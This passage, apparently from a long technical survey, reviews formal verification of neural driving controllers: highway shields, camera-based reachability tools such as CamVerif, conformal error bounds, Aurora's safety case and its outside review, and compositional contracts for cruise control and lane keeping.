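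The simulator also weakens what the shield results prove. Justified Speculative Control normally checks that the surroundings behave as the model assumes, and acts only while they do. In this simulator, the full check would have switched the shield off most of the time, so the researchers checked only whether the state lay in the invariant. They also loosened the check's speed limits, because simulated cars sometimes had speeds outside the permitted range. The absence of crashes in the shielded drives is therefore a test result rather than a proof. With 1,000 drives, it is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%.

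Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They always treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong, which they acknowledge will not always be justified. Both could be wrong about a real road.

### Adding steering and lane changes

Prebet and colleagues describe the two-car problem as the core question even on a road with several lanes, but the proof depends on there being a single lane because it assumes that no car can enter the gap. In the numerical example, a car that moved in 20 metres ahead at the same speed would immediately make the reserve negative, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing, even under full braking.

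A proof for several lanes would therefore need an assumption about how closely other cars may cut in. If they could cut in at any distance, no controller could be safe next to another car. One alternative is to assign probabilities to what others do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield that uses this approach for a car among pedestrians in a parking lot. The shield overrides the controller only when the chance of a collision exceeds a threshold. This approach does not provide a worst-case guarantee, and the result depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

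The model would also need sideways motion and limits on it. Bombarda and colleagues could not calculate a safe sideways distance because the case study's specification gives no maximum sideways acceleration. The fallback would have to change too. Braking is always permitted behind another car, but halfway through a lane change it could leave the ego vehicle across two lanes in front of faster traffic. The envelope would have to guarantee that at every moment the car could either complete the change or return to its original lane.

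Some simplified shields for lane changes already exist. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one for two or three lanes in the same simulator. Computing it took between 0.1 and 50 seconds. The shield enforces a fixed distance of 20 metres at speeds between 20 and 29 metres per second, which is enough only if the other cars drive gently. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 29 metres per second and the car ahead brakes from 20 to a standstill, the formula above requires 44 metres, even with instant reactions and both cars braking at 5 metres per second squared.

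The controller also needs data on the relevant cars. In the 800 drives that Bombarda and colleagues ran with an enforcer, the only crash occurred on a three-lane road. The simulator reported only the four nearest cars ahead, which did not include the one in the ego vehicle's own lane until the ego vehicle had overtaken a car in another lane. At one decision per second, the enforcer then reacted too late. There were no crashes at two decisions per second, but a proof would still need a model that includes the limited view.

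## Controllers that steer from camera images or an uncertain position

A collision is defined by positions, but a network that steers from a camera receives only pixels. A small colour image of 49 by 49 pixels contains 7,203 numbers, and most combinations of them look like static. A proof only has to cover images the camera could take from somewhere on the road, so it needs a model of how positions produce images. Researchers have computed the images from a 3-D model of the scene or trained a second network to generate them. Others do not model the images and instead bound the error in the position estimated from them.

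### Positions that give the same picture

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues place a vehicle in a synthetic scene made of coloured triangles, as in a video game. At each step the camera takes a picture, a network chooses left, straight or right, and the vehicle moves in a straight line until the next picture. The vehicle is modelled as a point, and its state is its position in three dimensions. The camera always faces the same way, even when the vehicle moves to one side.

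The verification covers a reach-avoid property, which requires every trajectory from the initial region to get beyond a plane across the road without touching a triangle. The check includes the whole path between camera images. The vehicle gets beyond the plane almost by definition, because in the model every command moves it forward by at least a fixed amount.

The method exploits the fact that a digital image is made of whole pixels. Suppose that a corner of a triangle has sideways position x₀ and depth z₀, and the camera is at x and z. If the focal length is l and a pixel is p wide, the corner appears in pixel column

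a = ⌊l·(x₀ − x) / (p·(z − z₀))⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The column stays the same while the camera moves sideways within an interval of width p·(z − z₀)/l. For the camera in the experiments, this is about 14.6 centimetres for a corner 10 metres away.

An image-invariant region is a set of positions from which the camera takes exactly the same picture. The network gives the same command throughout the region, so a single run of the network covers infinitely many positions. The algorithm moves the region according to that command, cuts the result into new invariant regions, and repeats until every region has passed the target plane or one has hit a triangle. It doesn't need to analyze the network's weights.

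The number of regions soon becomes unmanageable because every corner in view adds boundaries. With 1,000 corners, all 10 metres away, a patch of camera positions one centimetre square would contain roughly 6,400 regions. The tool, AirVerif, therefore groups regions that lead to the same command and encloses each group in one larger region. Starting from a cube of one cubic centimetre, it proved safety in scenes with up to 636 edges in at most 40 minutes. In a scene with 786 edges, it could handle only a quarter of that volume.

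### Interval images

A later tool, CamVerif, avoids most of this cutting. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, enclose all pictures from a region in an interval image, which gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values instead of a single colour. They compute it in three steps:

1. Take each triangle separately and find all the pictures of it that the camera could take from the region. One triangle has only a few corners, so this requires few invariant regions. For each pixel, record the range of colours and the range of distances to the triangle.
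2. For each pixel, find the triangle whose greatest possible distance is smallest. Any triangle that is certainly farther away is hidden at that pixel, so discard it.
3. Give the pixel a range that covers the colours of all remaining triangles.

In one example, a red triangle stands in front of a green one on a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle is always 10 to 10.5 units away and the green one at least 20, so the pixel is certainly red. At a pixel near the red triangle's edge, the camera could see red, green or white. An interval image gives each pixel a range for each colour channel, and the smallest ranges that include these three colours run from 0 to 255 in every channel. Those ranges include all other colours, so the interval image contains many pictures that the camera could never take.

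The network verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then determines, for each of the three commands, whether any picture within the ranges would produce it. The ranges are sound if each triangle has a single colour. The published algorithm gives a triangle the colour of one corner, but the renderer blends the colours of all three, so the colours in a triangle with a gradient could fall outside the computed range.

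### Searching the paths

CamVerif builds a tree of regions, starting from the initial region. For each command that the network might give somewhere in a region, CamVerif adds a branch with the region's new position and checks whether the space swept during the move touches a triangle. If every branch passes the target plane without contact, the vehicle is safe.

When a branch touches a triangle, the collision may be spurious, because the interval image may allow a command that the network never gives there. CamVerif works backwards from the triangle to the last region where several commands seemed possible and picks out the positions there that would lead to the collision. It then computes a new interval image, usually with narrower ranges, for these positions alone.

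- If the network can no longer give the command that leads to the triangle, the collision is spurious.
- If the network can give only that command, the search continues backwards. When no earlier region with several commands remains, the collision is real.
- If several commands are still possible, CamVerif cuts the positions into small cubes and tests each one. After a set number of rounds, it uses exact invariant regions for whatever is left.

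Because of this last resort, the procedure always gives the right answer in principle, whereas the reachability tools described earlier can end without one. In practice, the procedure can take too long.

### What CamVerif proved

The tests used a quadcopter that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The quadcopter's network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the robot's network is slightly smaller. The table shows a selection of the runs.

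| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | AirVerif | CamVerif | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min | safe |
| Road with obstacle, 1 cm starting cube | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3.2 h | safe |
| Same scene, 3 cm starting cube | 39 | 10.5 m | hung | 63 min | unsafe |
| Trees | 9,987 | 6.5 m | hung | 39 min | safe |
| Trees | 9,987 | 25.5 m | hung | stopped at 20 h | undecided |
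| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | hung | 36 h | safe |
| London, from map data | 68,400 | 10.5 m | hung | 82 h | safe |

CamVerif completed 28 runs, finding 21 safe and 7 unsafe. AirVerif hung on 13 of those 28 runs. Another five runs, all with the target 25.5 metres away, were undecided after 20 hours. Habeeb and colleagues expect CamVerif to prove all the scenes safe given enough time, but an undecided run could also turn out to be unsafe.

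The starting regions are so small that no driver could position a vehicle precisely enough to start in one. In the scene with 39 edges, a one-centimetre cube was safe and a three-centimetre cube was not, so a safe result for one cube is little evidence about a start a few centimetres away.

The distances also span few steps. In the simplest scene, CamVerif examined 12 regions in a single line to cover 10.5 metres, so the modelled vehicle moves nearly 0.9 metres between pictures. The real quadcopter takes a picture about every 33 milliseconds, so it would have to fly at about 95 kilometres per hour to move that far between pictures. At a more ordinary speed, the tree would need many more levels to cover the same distance.

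The London result is weaker than its size suggests. By the published counts, the interval images in this scene ruled out none of the three commands in any of the 403 regions examined, so CamVerif followed all three everywhere and found no collision. The proof would hold for any controller that chooses among these commands, much like the five-step bound for the overtaking car. In the simplest scene, by contrast, the network analysis ruled out 24 of 36 possible branches.

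All these proofs assume a static scene, perfect images and exact motion. Extending the method to a car that turns would require adding the heading to the state, because turning the camera changes the whole image. A triangle model also leaves out much of what a real camera captures. To support the use of synthetic scenes, Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which 93.3% of the behaviours safe in simulation were also safe on the track. This is encouraging for testing, but about one in 15 of these behaviours was not safe on the track.

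### Images from a generative model

A trained network can replace the triangle scene. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Their encoder reduces each 80 by 64 pixel greyscale image from the driving simulator CARLA to eight numbers, called latent variables.

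They verify, for example, that the controller always steers right when the image indicates a right turn. They encode images associated with steering right as points in the eight-dimensional latent space and enclose those points in a convex shape. They then join the decoder to the controller, so that the combined network turns a point in the latent space into a steering value. Alpha-beta-CROWN checks that this value is at least zero for every point in the shape.

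Two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, were tested on five such statements. Both passed all five on clean images, and each check took less than a second. When the brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original, ResNet18 failed the right-turn statement. NvidiaNet failed a narrower one, about steering values between 0.1 and 0.4, when the brightness varied by only 20%. Checking ranges of pixel values directly took up to ten times as long.

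The check is open-loop, with no road, obstacle or equation for the car's motion, so none of these results proves that the car avoids collisions or stays on the road. A controller that outputs zero (straight ahead) for every image of a sharp right-hand bend would satisfy the right-turn statement, but the car would leave the road. Parameshwaran and Wang leave combining the check with a vehicle model to future work.

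The check also depends on which images the shape represents. The shape is built from samples within two standard deviations of their average, so it can leave out unusual views, which may be the dangerous ones. It is also unclear how the images were sorted. The paper's text describes labels recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but its formula sorts images by the output of the controller under test. If the formula was used, an image of a right-hand bend where the controller wrongly steers left would never enter the right-turn set.

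Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) include the vehicle's motion in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They train a network to generate the camera image from the vehicle's state, then connect it to the controller and the equations of motion so that a reachability tool can follow a set of states through this loop step by step. Earlier image generators also took a random input to vary their images. A verifier has to allow for every value of that input, which adds many images the camera would never produce. Removing the random input made the computed bounds on how well a property holds 1.9 to 69 times narrower across four test systems.

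In one of these systems, a car in CARLA must never hit the vehicle ahead and must stop within a set distance of it. The second requirement works like a target set, because it rules out stopping much too early.

The proof covers the control loop with generated images, not the one with the camera. The image generator is trained to produce images that lead to nearly the same commands as the real ones, with more weight on the pixels that affect the controller. This makes the commands similar on average, but a proof requires a limit on the largest difference. If an engineer could prove such a limit for every state, the proof could treat the difference as bounded actuation noise. Comparing commands at sampled states can only estimate the limit.

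### Worst-case errors in the estimated state

Many vehicles estimate their position and heading from the image, then steer from that estimate. A proof can then leave out the image and allow for errors in the estimate, as the cross-wind proof did with a fixed bound on sensor error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this numerically for vehicles with a heading.

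They assume that the controller receives z + s, where z is the true state and each component of the error s stays within a fixed bound. Within these bounds, the error can take any value at any moment, as if an opponent chose it to cause a crash. Let ℓ(z) be the distance from z to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The method computes V(z, t), the smallest value of ℓ that the opponent can bring about between time t and the horizon. In discrete steps of length Δ, the calculation is

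V(z, t) = min{ℓ(z), minimum over s of V(z′, t + Δ)},

where z′ is the state that follows when the controller steers from z + s. At the horizon V equals ℓ, and the calculation works backwards from there. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, on a grid of states. If V is positive at the starting state, no permitted sequence of errors can cause a failure before the horizon.

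Their main test is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. It has the same equations of motion as the overtaking car. A neural network estimates the sideways offset and heading error from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula then sets the rate of turn. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline within the 20-second horizon. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a graphics card.

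The guarantee is deterministic. If both errors stay within their bounds throughout the 20 seconds, the aircraft stays on the runway. Lin and colleagues chose the bounds based on the network's errors on a set of simulated test images. They could verify the aircraft's starting state with bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of these errors. When the bounds covered 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, though controllers with other settings remained safe.

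The 99.68% figure is not the probability of a safe run. If the aircraft took ten pictures per second and each error independently had a 99.68% chance of staying within the bounds, all 200 errors in a run would do so only about 53% of the time. The theorem would not cover the other runs, though they might well be safe too, because the errors in a run with one large error rarely follow the worst possible pattern.

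In the second test, a neural controller steers a lunar rover among obstacles at 1 metre per second. With the headlights off, the rover's position error may grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Alpha-beta-CROWN first bounds the steering commands the network could give at each grid point, and the method then assumes the worst command within those bounds, which is sound but cautious. Computing the bounds took about 30 minutes, and the rest took about 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used the result to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark before needing its headlights.

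Lin and colleagues also ran random simulations of the rover's original, non-neural controller. Even 10,000 runs from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. In a simpler scene with one obstacle, the set of states that the reachability tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was up to 3.2 times as large as the set from the worst-case calculation. The main drawback of the Hamilton-Jacobi method is that its grid, like the overtaking car's lattice, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The rover's grid already has 100 million points, counting those for time. The solution is also approximate between grid points, and Lin and colleagues do not report a bound on the error.

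### Statistical error bounds

Camera errors rarely have a known maximum, but conformal prediction can use recorded data to bound them with high probability. Suppose an engineer records 99 drives and notes the largest estimation error in each. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 values. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded values. The method does not require errors to follow a bell curve or to be independent within a drive.

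The difficulty comes from applying such a bound separately at each step. If each step has a 5% chance of an error beyond its bound, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as the sum of the chances for all the steps.

| Steps | Whole-drive guarantee from 95% per step | If the steps were independent | Level needed per step for 95% overall | Fewest recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
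| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 99% | 99 |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 99.5% | 199 |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 99.75% | 399 |
| 70 | 0% | 3% | 99.93% | 1,399 |

After 20 steps, the per-step bounds guarantee nothing about a whole drive, because in the worst case every drive has one bad step, at a moment that varies between drives. Keeping 95% overall requires a stricter level at each step, which takes more recorded drives and widens the error bounds. The last row matches the 70 steering commands in the racing car's proof, and there each bound would have to cover all but one drive in 1,400.

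A single bound based on the largest error of each drive, as in the example with 99 drives, covers the whole drive without adding up any risks, but it applies everywhere, even though large errors may occur only in certain places. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore divide the state space into regions and compute a bound for each, using the largest error in each recorded drive while the vehicle was in that region. The total risk is then the sum over regions instead of steps, so with five regions at 1% each, it is 5% however many steps the drive has.

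Setting a separate error bound for each region suits errors that depend on the vehicle's position or speed, such as blurred images at high speed or the reflected laser rays that affected the small racing car. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters trial solutions, chooses the region boundaries and divides the risk among the regions. It gives tighter bounds to regions that the vehicle visits often or early in the drive, because an early overestimate of the reachable set grows with every later step. A reachability tool then treats the regional bounds as worst-case limits. When the set of possible states overlaps several regions, the tool must follow each case separately, so Geng and colleagues merge cases that have become similar.

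In their theorem, α is the accepted risk. With probability at least 1 − α, the vehicle's state stays inside the computed reachable set at every step up to the horizon. If α is 0.05 and none of these reachable sets touches the unsafe set, a drive is safe with a probability of at least 95%. A similar bound over whole drives would also turn the taxiing result of Lin and colleagues, which covers only individual test errors, into a probability of safety.

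The probability covers both random starting states and random errors, so it is an average over starts and has the same weakness as the Monte Carlo averages discussed at the beginning. The drives must also be recorded with the same controller and in the conditions where the vehicle will operate, so recordings made in dry weather provide no guarantee in rain.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and a one-tenth-scale racing car. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, one neural network interpreted images and another controlled the car. On the racing car, a neural network interpreted laser readings. In both tests, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with an earlier conformal method that varies the bounds over time. A conventional feedback controller steered the racing car, so that test covers neural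 perception but not neural steering.

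## Where formal proof enters the safety case of a road vehicle

Each proof described so far covers one kind of driving in one model. A company that puts a driverless vehicle on public roads has to justify much more, including how the vehicle responds when a tyre bursts or rain blocks a camera. Aurora, an American company that runs driverless trucks in Texas, sets out its justification in a safety case. Its public documents rely on tests, engineering analysis and audits, and contain no formal proof about a neural network.

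### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes how Aurora builds one. The top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. Five narrower claims support it: the vehicle is safe in normal driving, it is safe when something fails, the company finds and fixes problems, the vehicle can cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Each of these divides further, until every branch ends in evidence such as a test result or a record of staff training. Slides from Aurora (2024) put the total at 460 claims.

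The claims in a safety case depend on how the vehicle is used. If a human operator sits in the cab, the case includes claims about hiring and training operators. If the truck drives without an operator, the company must instead show that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop.

Beuse and Lieu explain that the framework specifies what the evidence must show but not how engineers should show it. A mathematical proof could therefore support a claim, as a test can.

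### What Aurora relies on

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) came out shortly before the company began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston. Much of the evidence it describes comes from simulation. Aurora runs thousands of variations on the crash types catalogued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It also recreated fatal crashes that involved heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. Aurora reports that its system would have prevented all 29 of those in which it could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. On test tracks, Aurora collects data on rare situations such as a person lying in the road.

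Aurora comes closest to formal methods with an approach it calls "Verifiable AI". Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, explains that engineers program the hard rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants", and that the system learns to drive within those rules by observing expert drivers. These invariants are programmed rules, unlike those in the earlier proofs, which are sets of states. A rule about red lights prevents a collision only if the cameras recognise the light and the truck can stop in time, and neither Urmson's article nor the safety report contains a proof that these conditions hold.

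Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argues that logical rules cannot describe good driving. His example is a lane change into a gap so small that the truck would crowd the driver behind, where the right decision depends on whether that driver seems to be making room. This is a good reason not to specify all of a truck's behaviour in logic, but a safety proof needs to specify much less. The highway proof described earlier excludes only actions that could make a collision unavoidable, and leaves the choice among the others to the network.

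Aurora describes its report as a high-level guide, so the company may have proofs that it has not published.

### The outside review

In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case, a company that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, to review its safety case. The review took three months. Edge Case says it examined the structure of the whole argument but checked only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It compared the work with NHTSA's safety elements and with industry documents including UL 4600, ISO 26262 and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. It concluded that the case is "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

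The two companies are connected through Urmson, who sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this in its announcement. It says he has no part in choosing projects and does not review or influence the content of reports.

The announcement doesn't say how many claims were sampled or whether any of them lacked good evidence. If five of 460 claims had weak evidence, a reviewer who checked 46 at random would miss all five about 59% of the time. Edge Case says it confirmed that Aurora's claims "are backed by hard facts", but a sample can't establish that for the whole case.

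Other developers have commissioned similar reviews. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme over several months. Audits like these check whether a company has a sound safety argument and keeps it up to date, but they do not prove how a controller behaves.

### Two controllers that depend on each other

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) brings formal proof closer to ordinary vehicle development. Nenchev, who worked for the BMW Group at the time, and colleagues verified the program code of two common driving functions, adaptive cruise control (which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead) and lane keeping (which steers).

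Let v be the car's speed, v_T the speed of the vehicle ahead, h the gap between them, d the car's distance from the middle of the lane, θ its heading and θ_r the direction of the road. The model is

v̇ = a,  ḣ = v_T − v,  ḋ = v·(θ − θ_r),  θ̇ = v·κ.

Cruise control sets the acceleration a, and lane keeping sets the curvature κ of the car's path (1 divided by the radius of the bend). The two functions affect each other because speed appears in both steering equations and because tyre grip limits how fast a car can take a bend.

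Nenchev and colleagues give each controller an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies the conditions the controller may rely on and those it must ensure. This avoids verifying both controllers together, which would require a larger model.

| | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Curvature of at most 0.15 per metre; vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 2 m/s² | Speed between 1 and 130 km/h; road direction within 0.1 radians |
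| Guarantees | Gap of at least 5 m and 0.8 s; speed low enough for the bend | Car within 2 m of the middle of the lane |

The speed condition is

v ≤ √(g·μ/κ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, here 0.8.

The proof for each controller has two stages. A program first computes a controlled invariant set. Every state in this set has at least one permitted command that keeps the car inside the set, however the vehicle ahead behaves or the road changes within the assumptions. A verifier then checks that the controller always chooses such a command. It only has to look one step ahead, because the set is invariant under any controller that passes. The researchers computed ten sets for cruise control, each for a different curvature, and 13 for lane keeping, each for a different speed. Their theorem states that the combined system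 is safe if both controllers pass.

### When one controller breaks the contract

On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the contract allows 28 metres per second (101 km/h). If a faulty cruise controller holds 30 metres per second, following the bend would take a sideways acceleration of 9 metres per second squared, but the tyres can supply only 7.85. The tightest path the car can take at that speed has a radius of about 115 metres, so after 57 metres, or 1.9 seconds, the car is 2 metres outside its intended path.

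In this example, the lane-keeping controller commanded the correct curvature, and its proof still holds in the model, where the car follows any commanded curvature exactly. The proof no longer applies to the real car because the lateral model leaves out friction. Leaving friction out is acceptable only if the other controller keeps the speed low enough.

A wet road can break the contract even if neither controller is faulty. If the friction coefficient μ falls to 0.4, the speed limit for the same bend drops from 101 to 71 km/h.

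The contract also does not cover changes in curvature, because each of the published sets assumes a fixed curvature. A car may drive at 130 km/h on a nearly straight road, but its limit falls to 101 km/h as soon as it enters the bend that follows. Even at 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking in the model, it would need two seconds to slow to that speed. Allowing only the states that are safe for every permitted curvature would solve the problem, but it would limit the car to 26 km/h on all roads. It would be better to give the controllers a preview of the road, as Nenchev and colleagues suggest.

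Braking in a bend exposes another gap, because tyres share their grip between braking and turning. At 101 km/h in this bend, turning uses all of the grip, so the car cannot also brake at the 4 metres per second squared that the cruise-control proof assumes. To keep that much braking available, the speed limit in the contract would have to be lowered to about 94 km/h.

Some of the limits in the contracts are also lenient. The front vehicle is assumed to brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle, and an emergency stop would break this assumption. The lane-keeping guarantee allows the middle of the rear axle to be 2 metres from the middle of the lane, which would put it over the line in a lane 3.6 metres wide.

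### Which controllers passed

Nenchev and colleagues checked seven controllers from the literature, of which one was a neural network.

| Controller | Function | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Cruise control | Counterexample | 3.0 min |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise control | Counterexample | 5.1 min |
| Model-predictive | Cruise control | Proved safe | 6.1 min |
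| Neural network, 30 hidden units | Cruise control | Counterexample | 21.4 min |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | Counterexample | 2.5 min |
| Geometric | Lane keeping | Counterexample | 4.9 min |
| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | Proved safe | 7.8 min |

The two controllers that passed both plan several steps ahead using the same model and limits as the proof. The geometric controller also passed after the researchers doubled one of its tuning values. In the counterexamples, the neural network braked too little when the vehicle ahead slowed down. This work shows that a development team can find such a fault in minutes, but it does not provide a neural controller proved safe.

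The verifier for ordinary code, CBMC, explores the possible runs of a program. It could not finish the neural network within an hour, so the researchers divided the task into three steps:

1. CBMC ran the real network on two individual states.
2. CBMC checked the code that loads and runs a network, using a stand-in with three hidden units and random weights.
3. Marabou, the verifier used for the cross-wind car, searched the real network for counterexamples. This took one minute.

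The first step uses only two states, and one of them, a stationary car with no gap to the vehicle ahead, is outside the range that the contract covers. All three steps could miss a fault that appears only when the code runs the full network on other states.

Contracts are most useful when the software changes. If a company updates only its cruise control, it has to verify the new version and its interaction with lane keeping. It can reuse the existing lane-keeping proof only if the new controller satisfies the old contract. Nenchev and colleagues suggest running these checks automatically on each new version of the code.

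### What rules and standards ask for

Standards shape much of this work, but most of those Aurora uses are voluntary. Beuse and Lieu wrote in 2023 that the US had no federal safety standard for the performance of automated driving. Existing federal vehicle standards set test procedures with pass-or-fail criteria. NHTSA's 12 safety elements, which Aurora addresses in its public report, are part of a voluntary self-assessment.

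UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for judging how thorough a safety case is. Beuse and Lieu don't mention any verification method that it requires. They also note that it doesn't cover road tests with a human supervisor, so Aurora had to add its own claims for those.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a system meets a situation beyond its abilities. Aurora uses the standard's division of driving situations into known and unknown, safe and unsafe. The aim is to find unknown unsafe situations and then fix or avoid them. Formal verification could help find them even when it fails to prove safety. For example, it exposed unsafe decisions by the highway network that testing had missed.

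ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Nenchev and colleagues say the standard strongly advises verifying the code in a vehicle, but that such checks do not capture how the vehicle behaves on the road. They based their driving requirements on ISO 15622, which covers adaptive cruise control, and UN Regulation 79, which covers steering. They cite Regulation 79 for its lane-keeping requirements, not as requiring a mathematical proof.

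These accounts do not establish how much credit an approval authority would give a proof. That depends on the current wording of UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 (on artificial intelligence in road vehicles), and the UN and EU rules on automated driving. A developer would need to find this out before planning to replace any tests with a proof. Beuse and Lieu oppose making even the safety case compulsory because they think companies would then treat it as a formality, though Aurora has an obvious interest in that question.

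### Which claims a proof can support

A proof suits a claim about a specified manoeuvre under specified noise, such as keeping a safe gap behind a car that brakes no harder than a given limit. In a safety case, that claim would depend on at least three others. The correctness of the proof is a mathematical question, but showing that its assumptions hold on the road and that the vehicle runs the verified software requires other evidence.

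| Claim | What a proof could contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The truck keeps a safe gap | Covers every speed and gap in the model | Measured braking strength, delays and grip |
| It detects a person lying in the road | Shows how large an error the controller tolerates | Track tests and recorded sensor data |
| It copes with a driver who cuts in | Covers cut-ins within stated limits | Traffic data, and simulation beyond those limits |
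| It stops safely after a fault | Checks that the logic always selects a suitable response | Tests with deliberate faults, and backup hardware |
| A software update is safe | Can be rerun on the new version | Repeat tests and control of software versions |

Hardware faults can undermine a proof by changing the physical values it relies on. Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h). A truck that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 84 metres to stop from that speed. If a fault reduces its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 141 metres, and a gap that was safe with full braking may be 56 metres too short. The fault monitor therefore has to detect the loss of braking and report it to the controller, and the safety case needs separate evidence that it does so.

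Road tests alone could hardly establish the safety levels that developers aim for. According to the French article *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre*, Nvidia has made this argument for a reliability of about one critical event in tens of millions of driving hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million hours, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without an event. That would take a thousand vehicles driving day and night more than three years, and a major software change could outdate much of the evidence.

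A proof changes what the fleet has to measure. Suppose a theorem rules out hitting the vehicle ahead unless that vehicle brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. The rate of such collisions then cannot exceed the rate of such braking, which is more common and therefore easier to measure. But if a vehicle ahead brakes that hard once in 10,000 hours, the theorem alone guarantees only that there is at most one such collision per 10,000 hours on average, which is 1,000 times the target rate of one in 10 million hours. Most of these events would probably end without a collision, but the company would have to show this with simulations and track tests of how the truck responds to such braking.
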